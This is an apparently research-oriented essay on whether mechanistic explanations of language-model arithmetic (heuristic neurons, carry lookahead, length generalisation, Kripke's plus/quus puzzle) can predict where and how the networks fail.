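Addition of $n$-digit numbers is outside the class this theorem covers. To prove this, Huang, Yang and colleagues split the input into two halves of length $N$. In any transformer the theorem covers, the computation on the second half needs only about $C \log N$ bits of information from the first, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. But the sum depends on every digit of the first number. A 1,000-digit number contains about 3,300 bits, and doubling its length doubles that figure but adds only a constant to $C \log N$.

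This shows that the idealised learner's solutions must use more and more depth, precision or some other resource as the numbers grow. It doesn't prove that a trained network will fail as soon as the numbers get longer, and a suitable transformer may still exist for any fixed length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes the same point about copying text, where someone can construct a transformer for any given length but a trained one is unlikely to generalise to longer strings.

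The theorem also does not specify how large $N_0$ is. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of a C-RASP program, a training length that is always sufficient. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. The proof encodes equations in whole numbers, such as $x \cdot y = z$, as programs that accept a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equations. If someone could calculate a sufficient length, they could check all strings up to that length and find out whether any set of equations has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this in general.

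If the network also rounds numbers inside its attention heads, as real hardware does, it can count only up to a threshold, and one can calculate a sufficient training length. That length can still be exponential in the size of the program. For example, the condition "at least a million a's" is short to write, since a million takes only 20 bits, but a learner needs a string of a million symbols to distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

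*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many examples a learner needs. Its test case is the condition "an even number of a's, but no more than $k$". A C-RASP program exists for every $k$, yet transformers fail to generalise on this task even for $k = 50$. The paper's upper bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$ for this condition, but only polynomial for "more than $k$ a's". Upper bounds alone don't prove that one task is harder, but in the experiments transformers generalised much better on "more than $k$ a's". A program for the even-number condition can list the permitted counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), and this list grows with $k$, while a program for "more than $k$ a's" only has to store one number. So even when a task has a program, it may be harder to learn for all lengths if that program is essentially a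 list of cases.

Experiments on formal languages agree with the theory so far. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols kept high accuracy on strings of up to 500 when a C-RASP program existed, and got steadily worse when none did. But these results may not apply to Llama, because the theory mostly covers transformers with no position labels or with a separate label for each position, while Llama encodes positions by rotating internal vectors. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) says this method is harder to analyze theoretically.

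For arithmetic with single-token numbers, the mismatch is more basic, because the prompts for 226 + 68 and 700 + 608 are equally long and so neither tests length generalisation. An extension of the theory described in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), called C\*-RASP, also allows the vocabulary to grow, but its guarantee relies on a similarly idealised learner. Whether Llama's rules cover a particular sum below 1,000 depends on the rules themselves and can't be determined from a theorem about length.

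### Three demands on an explanation

"Say where the heuristics stop working" could mean three things, each more demanding than the last. The explanation could state which inputs it covers, predict which inputs the network fails on, or predict the wrong answers the network gives for those inputs.

A constructed bag of 110 rules shows the difference. A hundred are range rules, one for each block of ten results from 0–9 to 990–999, and the other ten are last-digit rules. Each active rule gives one vote to every result below 1,000 that fits its condition. On 340 + 218, the rules for "550 to 559" and "ends in 8" are active, so 558 gets two votes and every other number gets at most one. The bag gives the right answer on every sum below 1,000.

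| Demand | What the explanation would state for this bag |
|---|---|
| State the input domain | It covers two whole numbers whose sum is below 1,000 |
| Predict the region of failure | The bag fails on every sum of 1,000 or more |
| Predict the wrong answers | On 700 + 608, the answer ends in 8 and is below 1,000 |

The right answer to 700 + 608 is 1,308, which no rule promotes. The last-digit rule gives one vote to every number ending in 8 from 8 to 998. If a range rule is also active, the number ending in 8 within its block gets a second vote and wins. Either way, the network's answer ends in 8 and is at least 310 too small, which a researcher can check with a single prompt.

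Predicting the exact answer requires knowing how the range rules react to a sum that is too large for all of them.

| How the range rules treat 1,308 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Each rule is active only within its own block | A tie between 100 numbers that end in 8 |
| The top rule is active for everything from 990 upwards | 998 |
| Size wraps around at 1,000, so 1,308 looks like 308 | 308 |

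All three descriptions fit every sum below 1,000 equally well. The open-ended top rule is plausible because training on sums below 1,000 would not teach the network to switch it off at 1,000. Wrapping around would be natural if the network represented size with a wave of period 1,000. To choose between the descriptions without testing larger sums, a researcher would have to examine how the network computes each rule's condition, which a list of conditions and votes leaves out.

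### How far the rules determine their own limits

When an explanation gives the condition and the strength of every vote, anyone can calculate its coverage. Let $y(x)$ be the right answer to problem $x$, and let the score of a candidate be its total number of votes, weighted by strength. The coverage is then

$$K = \{x : \text{score}(y(x)) > \text{score}(c) \text{ for every } c \neq y(x)\}$$

A list of heuristics that can replace the neurons without changing the network's answers already predicts its wrong answers. The stronger demands therefore add nothing within the domain where the conditions are known to hold.

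Outside the domain, the calculation's accuracy depends on whether the stated conditions still describe when each heuristic is active. A label such as "results between 150 and 180" summarises what a neuron does on problems with operands up to 300. The same neuron might also be active when both operands are near 800, and the label would not include those cases.

Tokenisation adds a further complication. If the tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, the answer 1,308 becomes "130" followed by "8". The correct first token then ends in 0, but the last-digit rule still promotes tokens that end in 8. If the network does begin with "998", it may write more digits, so the prediction that its answer will be too small holds only if it stops after one token.

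A long operand creates a different problem because it can be split into several tokens. In 1,700 + 608, the first operand would become "170" and "0", and a neuron that is active for numbers near 170 might respond to the first token. The attention head that normally copies the first operand might also copy only one of the two tokens. To cover such cases, the explanation has to state its conditions in terms of tokens and their positions, because a condition on the operand's value doesn't determine how the network will react to its tokens.

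A program is a more convenient explanation here because it specifies an output for inputs of any length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, point out that circuits are usually tied to particular input lengths and templates. They rewrote small transformers as programs in a variant of RASP and removed as many parts as they could, while requiring the program to match the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for networks that generalise to longer inputs, but it didn't succeed for networks that fail to generalise. Those are the networks whose limits most need explaining, and a network that uses a bag of heuristics may well be one of them.

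### Should an explanation answer for inputs outside its domain?

An account of how Llama 3 8B adds numbers up to 300 covers only those problems, so a wrong prediction for 700 + 608 wouldn't refute it. The network might use other neurons for answers longer than one token, and it would be odd to call the account incomplete because it omits neurons that play no part in the problems it covers. The inputs outside a given domain are also endless, and include numbers written as words, numbers with typos and sums in the middle of a story. If a complete explanation had to predict the network's answer to all of them, explaining addition would mean explaining nearly the whole network.

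There is a good case for requiring only that an explanation state its domain. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify what they are explaining precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture. A stated domain is part of that specification, but people must be able to tell whether an input belongs to it without running the network. This allows "additions with operands up to 300" but rules out "additions that the network gets right", which researchers come close to using when they test a circuit only on correctly answered prompts.

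A claim about a mechanism should do more than state its domain, since even a stored table of answers can have a stated domain. If a neuron is active *because* the result lies between 150 and 180, it should be inactive when the result is 1,308, unless something else activates it. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions from a component's supposed role, including predictions about what should stay the same, and testing whether an explanation still holds when conditions change.

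Predictions outside the domain are also one of the easiest ways to tell the constructed bag from the schoolbook method. The two give the same answer for every sum below 1,000, so no number of correct answers there can distinguish them. On 700 + 608, the schoolbook method gives 1,308 and the bag gives a smaller number.

A conditional prediction is consistent with both arguments. The explanation can include the prediction that the answer to 700 + 608 will end in 8 and be below 1,000 if these rules alone determine it and their conditions hold for larger sums. Researchers don't have to claim that no other neurons will take part. If the network answers 1,308, either other neurons contributed or the conditions were wrong, and researchers can use ablation to find out which.

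It seems reasonable to require conditional predictions of this kind from a complete explanation, because they follow from what it already claims about its parts. Requiring it to predict every wrong answer unconditionally is reasonable only within the stated domain. Outside that domain, such predictions require knowledge of other mechanisms that the explanation was not meant to describe.

### Plus and quus

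There is an old philosophical argument that finite behaviour can't determine which function someone is computing. Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises the example. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 now has to work out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because what this person meant by "+" in the past was not plus but "quus":

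$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has done so far fits both plus and the alternative function. Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind makes it true that they meant plus. This goes further than saying that other people lack the evidence to tell which function the person meant.

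Kripke rejects the natural reply that people mean plus if they are disposed to answer any addition problem with the sum, including problems they have never met. He objects that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and if their dispositions defined the function, those mistakes would count as right answers.

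Defenders of the reply can ask what the person would answer with unlimited memory and no slips. But nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, and stipulating that they would give the sum assumes what the reply was supposed to show.

Another reply is that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke accepts that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but only if some fact would make one of them true, which is what the sceptic denies. Kripke's book instead offers a "sceptical solution", on which we can properly say that someone means plus if their answers agree with their community's. Crispin Wright (1984) argues that, where objective meaning is concerned, the community does no better than the individual. A community, like an individual, has worked out only finitely many sums. Other philosophers respond that meaning plus is a basic fact, which doesn't need to be explained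 in terms of anything else.

Knowing a network's mechanism removes part of the puzzle, because the weights and hardware determine an output for every prompt the network can accept, even untried ones. If the top range rule in the constructed bag is open-ended, the bag outputs 998 for 700 + 608. Its outputs match plus on every sum below 1,000, but its mechanism shows that it computes a function closer to quus, one that equals the sum up to 999 and some number in the 990s after that.

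To say that a network computes the plus function, we have to idealise, because plus also applies to numbers too large for any network to take in. For a network that adds in columns, we can imagine more columns and repeat the same step in each. For the bag of heuristics, we would have to imagine new rules, such as one for results from 1,300 to 1,309. To give that rule the right condition, we would have to know that 700 + 608 falls in that range, so we would be using addition to show that the network adds. Kripke finds the same circularity in appeals to idealised dispositions. We can therefore ignore limits on a network's resources without changing its method, but ignoring limits on what its rules cover would change the method. This justifies saying that the column network adds and that the bag adds only up to 999.

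If the column network uses the same weights for every column, its mechanism explains why, given more room, it would repeat the same step in the 58th column, because a different step would require a different network. The mechanism doesn't explain this if each column has its own trained position label, because the network could respond to a new label in any way.

The theory of length generalisation has a version of this problem that is about evidence rather than meaning. A learner has to find the shortest input on which two programs of limited size disagree, and a program like quus can agree with the right one on all inputs up to a great length. Because the programs are limited in size, finitely many examples are enough to exclude every rival. But Yang and colleagues showed that when attention isn't rounded, no general method can calculate how long those examples have to be.

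Their work also shows that the choice of idealisation can change which function a network computes. Take a network that compares the number of a's in a string with the number of b's. It can decide which letter is more common in strings of any length if we ignore rounding inside attention, but if we include the rounding, it can count only up to a threshold and will get some strings wrong beyond some length. The weights are the same in both cases, so anyone who explains the network by naming its function also has to state which details of the hardware they are ignoring.

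The mechanism doesn't determine which outputs count as mistakes, whichever idealisation we choose. The constructed bag adds votes to produce both 558 for 340 + 218 and 998 for 700 + 608. We call 998 wrong because we wanted the network to add the two numbers.

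## Have mechanistic explanations predicted where networks fail?

Predicting a network's mistakes is a demanding test of an explanation, because knowing the right answers isn't enough to do it. Several studies have checked explanations against networks' errors, with very mixed success.

### Why Llama 3 8B gets some problems wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could give a wrong answer. Too few heuristics might apply to the problem, or enough might apply but support the right answer too weakly. The second could happen because some neurons don't respond to a problem that their rule covers, or because the vectors the neurons add hardly raise the right answer's logit.

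To test these ideas, the researchers randomly sampled 50 problems the model gets right and 50 it gets wrong. They counted the heuristic neurons whose rules each problem satisfies, and found more on average for the problems it gets wrong. This contradicts the idea that errors come from a shortage of heuristics. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by how much its vector favours the right answer, and added up the results for each problem. The total was slightly higher on average for the problems the model gets right. They conclude that the failures come mainly from weak support for the right answer.

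This is weak evidence, because two groups can differ slightly on average and still overlap almost completely. For example, if the totals in both groups followed bell curves of equal width and the right group's average were 0.3 standard deviations higher, a random problem from the right group would have a higher total than a random one from the wrong group only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

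The total also ignores the other candidates, which matter because the highest total wins. The researchers could use the same activations and vectors to add up the contributions to every candidate and check whether the winner is the wrong answer the model gave. They don't report this check, although it would be the most direct test of their account of errors.

The mix of operators may also explain part of the difference. Llama 3 8B is less accurate at division and multiplication than at addition and subtraction. There are about 90,000 valid divisions but few valid multiplications, because the product has to fit in one token. By my count, divisions therefore make up about 57% of the model's errors and 38% of its correct answers. If the samples of right and wrong answers had these proportions, the researchers were partly comparing divisions with other problems, and each operator has its own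 set of neurons and rules. Comparing right and wrong answers within each operator would avoid this.

The faithfulness and knockout tests covered only problems that the model gets right, so an account could pass all of them without helping us predict which problems the model gets wrong. This is roughly true of the heuristic account of arithmetic. Its simplest prediction, that the model fails more often on problems that match fewer rules, turned out to be false. This doesn't refute the account, since rules can differ in strength.

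### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Errors are easier to study when there are only two possible answers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two lengths or masses is larger. Each quantity consists of a number $r$ between 0.001 and 10,000 and a unit of size $s$. The right answer depends on the sign of what they call the quantity margin:

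$$QM = \underbrace{(\log r_1 - \log r_2)}_{\text{number difference}} + \underbrace{(\log s_1 - \log s_2)}_{\text{unit difference}}$$

If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 (in base-10 logarithms) and the unit difference is −2. These add up to a margin of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All seven models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and became less accurate as it approached zero. This pattern is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model that converted both quantities to the same unit with a small random error would also fail mostly on close comparisons.

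The researchers therefore measured how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other, as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers' tokens. They used 20,000 comparisons to fit linear formulas that predict this preference from various features, and tested the formulas on 5,000 others. The table shows how much of the variance each formula explains for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the margin is at most 0.2 in either direction, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller one.

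| Features in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Number difference and unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Signs of the two differences | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Whether the two differences exceed various thresholds | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| All the heuristic features together | 88.6% | 68.7% |

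The formula that does best on close comparisons uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger. In a close comparison between different metric units, these two cues always conflict, because the quantity in the smaller unit must have the larger number for the two to be close. The formula therefore gives the same preference whichever quantity is larger. If the unit cue is stronger, it correctly favours 1.2 m over 110 cm but also wrongly favours 1.2 m over 130 cm. So this account predicts particular mistakes. Because there are only two possible answers, predicting that the model will fail also means predicting its answer.

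The last row shows why it is risky to judge an explanation by its average. The formula with all the heuristic features is the best overall, but it does worse than the signs alone on close comparisons, where most of the errors are.

However, the contrast between 2% and 76% exaggerates how badly the correct rule does. The formula for the quantity margin is a straight line, which hardly changes between −0.2 and 0.2. It would explain little of the variance in that range even for a model that always picked the larger quantity with full confidence, because that model's preference would jump at zero. The features for numbers and units include their signs, which can produce such a jump, but the features don't include the sign of the margin. Also, when both quantities have the same unit, choosing the larger number is the correct rule, so the success of the signs on those pairs isn't evidence of a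 heuristic. The drop in accuracy does show that the models often fail to follow the correct rule on close comparisons. I expect that the signs would still explain more than the margin on pairs with different units, but by less than the table suggests.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models, using distributed alignment search. They took the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another, put both into a third prompt, and predicted the new answer from the sum of the two. In Qwen3-4B-Base, swaps at the last token of the second unit gave the predicted answer about 88% of the time in layer 8 and about 94% in layer 16, compared with 50% by chance. Swaps of other variables, such as the two quantities on a common scale, did worse in every layer they reported. The number and unit differences also did better than the other variables in the other models and unit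 systems they tested.

These results support the claim that the models represent the two differences separately. They are weaker evidence for heuristics, because the high-level model in this test adds the two differences and checks whether the total is positive. That rule is correct, so a network that followed it exactly would never make a mistake. The interventions therefore support an account in which the models use the exact differences, whereas the regression favours one in which they use only the signs on close comparisons.

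A more specific swap could distinguish the two. When the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, a researcher could replace the number difference of 1.96 with a difference of 3 from another prompt. If the model uses exact differences, the total becomes positive and the answer should change to the first quantity. If it uses only signs, the answer should stay the same, because both number differences are positive. Signs can't be the whole mechanism, though, because the models are accurate on comparisons such as 9,000 cm with 1 m, where the cues conflict in the same way but the margin is large.

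Sasaki and colleagues say their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism. They present the cues as a simpler description of what the models do, and they count any comparison rule based on simple cues as a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair. The account also covers only models that answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning often converts the units explicitly before it answers.

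### Looking one digit ahead

For addition, the most successful prediction of errors concerns carries. Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model already has to take account of a carry that starts in the last column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. On their account, a model that adds $k$ numbers chooses the carry into the current column as follows:

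- It adds up the digits in the next column to the right.
- It works out what that column would pass on if it received the smallest possible carry, which is 0, and if it received the largest, which is $k-1$ for up to ten numbers.
- If the two results are the same, it uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one of them at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whether or not the ones digits do. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones digits do. The model has to guess whether there is a carry, and if it guesses wrong, it writes 3 as the first digit instead of 4.

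The idea came from linear probes on a model's internal vectors as the model writes the first digit. In Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes identified the first digit accurately, the second less accurately, and the last less than 24% of the time, where chance is about 10%.

Baeumel and colleagues then gave both models five sets of 100 additions with different patterns of carrying. The table shows an example from each set.

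| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | Prediction for the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | Right |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No | Right |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | Right |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes | A guess |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | A guess |

Both models did well on the first digit in the first three sets and poorly in the last two. The result for problems like 256 + 142 is the most convincing, because the one-digit account predicted that they would be hard. No column produces a carry, so someone who believed only that long chains of carries are hard would expect them to be among the easiest.

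The account is less exact about how often the models fail. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it allows 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of a sum of two numbers, and note that this is close to the measured values. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. If the digits are random, 9 is the most common sum, occurring 10% of the time, and guessing in those cases gives 95% accuracy overall. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of the four results are therefore above the 95% that the account allows.

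Even if all of Gemma's errors occurred when the tens add up to 9, it still got between 71% and 80% of those cases right. Always assuming that no carry arrives would give only 55%. So Gemma probably uses some information about the last column, which would fit with the probes predicting the last digit slightly better than chance. The account identifies the hard problems well but predicts too many errors on them.

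It can also be applied to sums of more than two numbers. When the digits are random, the last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the carry is uncertain for $k-1$ of these ten possibilities. A model that guesses in those cases has an expected accuracy of

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

for up to ten numbers. This gives 85% for four numbers and 55% for ten. (Baeumel and colleagues calculate 88% for four, again by treating all sums as equally likely.) They tested the models on sums of two to 11 numbers and found that accuracy on the first digit fell at about the predicted rate, although the models did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more. They already knew that accuracy falls as more numbers are added, so the new information was how fast it should fall.

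Much of this predicted fall comes from the random guess, not the short lookahead. When four numbers are added, a tens column that sums to 7 passes on an extra carry only if it receives a carry of 3, which happens about 2% of the time when the ones digits are random. A model that looked one column ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of the hundreds digits right, instead of 85%. A complete account of the failures therefore has to include how models guess, as well as the fact that they look one digit ahead.

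Llama 3 8B writes up to three digits in one token, and the probes could read all three digits of a short answer at once, so the model doesn't need to look ahead for the sums that Nikankin and colleagues studied. To test the one-digit account, Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit numbers, where the answer takes two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 and 6 make 9. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on problems like this but stayed high when the carry started in the hundreds. The test included no set in which the hundreds add up to 9 without a carry, so it doesn't separate the one-digit account from a general difficulty with chains of carries.

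All of this evidence comes from probes and accuracy on chosen problems. Baeumel and colleagues' account predicts errors fairly well, but it has passed no causal test because they didn't change anything inside the models. The heuristic account of arithmetic has passed causal tests but hasn't been shown to predict errors well.

### Rules found without looking inside

For some networks, researchers have predicted nearly every mistake without examining any internal values. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two numbers. Each network learns a list of divisors that grows during training, and it answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. The list contains products of small primes and of divisors of the base in which the network reads numbers.

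For example, a network that has learned the answers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 but not 3 or 6 would answer 2 for the pair 18 and 30, where the right answer is 6. Anyone with the list of learned answers can work out what the network will answer for a new pair, whether that answer is right or wrong. When the numbers in training were spread evenly over their range, the networks learned at most 38 of the answers from 1 to 100.

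In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) used the same approach on a harder task based on the Collatz sequence. The network receives an odd number $n$ and has to replace it with $(3n+1)/2$ repeatedly until the result is even, then halve that until the result is odd. From 37, this gives 56, then 28, 14 and 7, so the right answer is 7. The number of steps of each kind depends on the last binary digits of $n$.

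Fifty-six networks, each using a different number base from 2 to 57, were trained on about 300 million examples with inputs of up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. But all the networks learned the task in the same order, one group of inputs at a time. Each group consists of the numbers with a particular binary ending. Networks got less than 1% of a group right before learning it and over 95% afterward.

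The base-11 network, for example, had learned only the numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011. A quarter of odd numbers have the first ending and an eighth have the second, so the predicted accuracy was 37.5%, and the measured accuracy was 37%. The networks for bases 15 and 17, which both reached 81%, were both right or both wrong on 98% of the same 100,000 numbers.

The errors also follow a rule. In over 90% of failures, a network does the right arithmetic but takes the wrong number of steps, generally the largest number of steps it has learned so far. For example, a network that can handle one upward step followed by two halvings, but has not yet learned the inputs that need three halvings, would stop at 14 instead of 7 when given 37.

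Charton and Narayanan's observations account almost fully for the networks' answers. The researchers say the observations also account fully for the algorithms the networks learned, but this is less certain because different mechanisms could produce the same answers and errors. A network might first compute the number of steps and then apply one general calculation to every input. Or it might have a separate procedure for each binary ending and reuse a familiar one when the ending is new.

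An intervention could help decide between them. If the network stores the number of halvings as a separate value, copying that value from an input that needs two halvings into the run on another input should change the answer predictably, even for pairs of endings that never share a procedure. The difference matters for repairing the network. If the value is stored separately, correcting it might fix a whole group of errors. If it isn't, the network might have no procedure that gives the right answer.

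Finding the rule may also require looking inside the network. Both tasks have a well-understood mathematical structure, so Charton and Narayanan had good reasons to group numbers by their binary endings. Nobody has found a similar grouping for the 5% of problems that Llama 3 8B gets wrong. If those errors depend on which neurons respond weakly, the groups might look arbitrary to someone who sees only the problems and the answers.

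Still, these results set a high standard for explanations based on internals. Charton's list of divisors is far shorter than a list of 3,200 heuristics, and it predicts wrong answers. No one has yet shown that the list of heuristics can do that. If an account of a network's neurons predicted its errors less well than a short rule about its inputs, the account would be incomplete, no matter how many neurons it labeled.

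### Checking the mechanism on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also use a known mechanism to predict errors on new inputs. If a network normally gets a task right by computing certain intermediate values, they can check whether it computes them on a new input and expect an error if it doesn't. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

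Counterfactual simulation is a method for predicting whether a language model will answer a prompt correctly. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found that a language model does this by checking the price against each bound separately and then combining the results. To assess a new prompt, the researchers copy the internal value for one of these checks from that prompt into several others that the model is known to answer correctly. If those answers change as expected from the two-check explanation, the new prompt probably produced a proper value, and the researchers predict that the model's answer to it is right.

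They compared it with two common methods, one using the probability of the model's output and the other using a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the internal vector at the last token of the prompt. Each method gives every answer a score, and they measured how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows results for four of the ten ways they changed the prompts, and gives the best version of the output-probability method.

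| Task | What changed | Output probability | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | Currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| "Mary" and "John" sentences | Language of the names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recall of facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

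Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so someone who tested both only on familiar inputs would have chosen the probe, which fails when the currency changes. The probe found a pattern that correlates with correct answers in the original format, while the simulation tests values that the model uses to produce its answer.

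The advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. The exam questions cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, the output probability did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79).

These scores make finding errors look easier than it would be in practice, because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while the model is still right 91% of the time with the new currency format. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.86 means a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the errors would also flag about 25% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, that threshold would catch 72 of the 90 errors and raise about 230 false alarms.

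Huang, Tao and colleagues also found that parts of the network with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better, but not once the IIA was close to 1. Swapping some values in earlier layers strongly affected the answer, but those values were still poor predictors of errors on unfamiliar inputs. This is probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. An explanation with a high IIA can therefore identify a real cause of the right answers and still miss the step that fails.

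The method has to run the network several times on each new input to find out whether the mechanism is working. It detects failures but doesn't predict them from the explanation, as one can with the list of divisors or the one-digit rule for carries. It also assumes that the network has no other way to reach the right answer if the usual mechanism fails.

That assumption is doubtful for a bag of heuristics, where other rules can often make up for a missing one. Such a network has no single intermediate value to check, and its output already shows how far the winning answer leads. A researcher could instead count the rules that should apply to a problem but whose neurons stay inactive, and test whether this count is higher for wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that these inactive neurons cause some errors, but the total they measured also includes neurons that activate but contribute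 only weakly to the answer.
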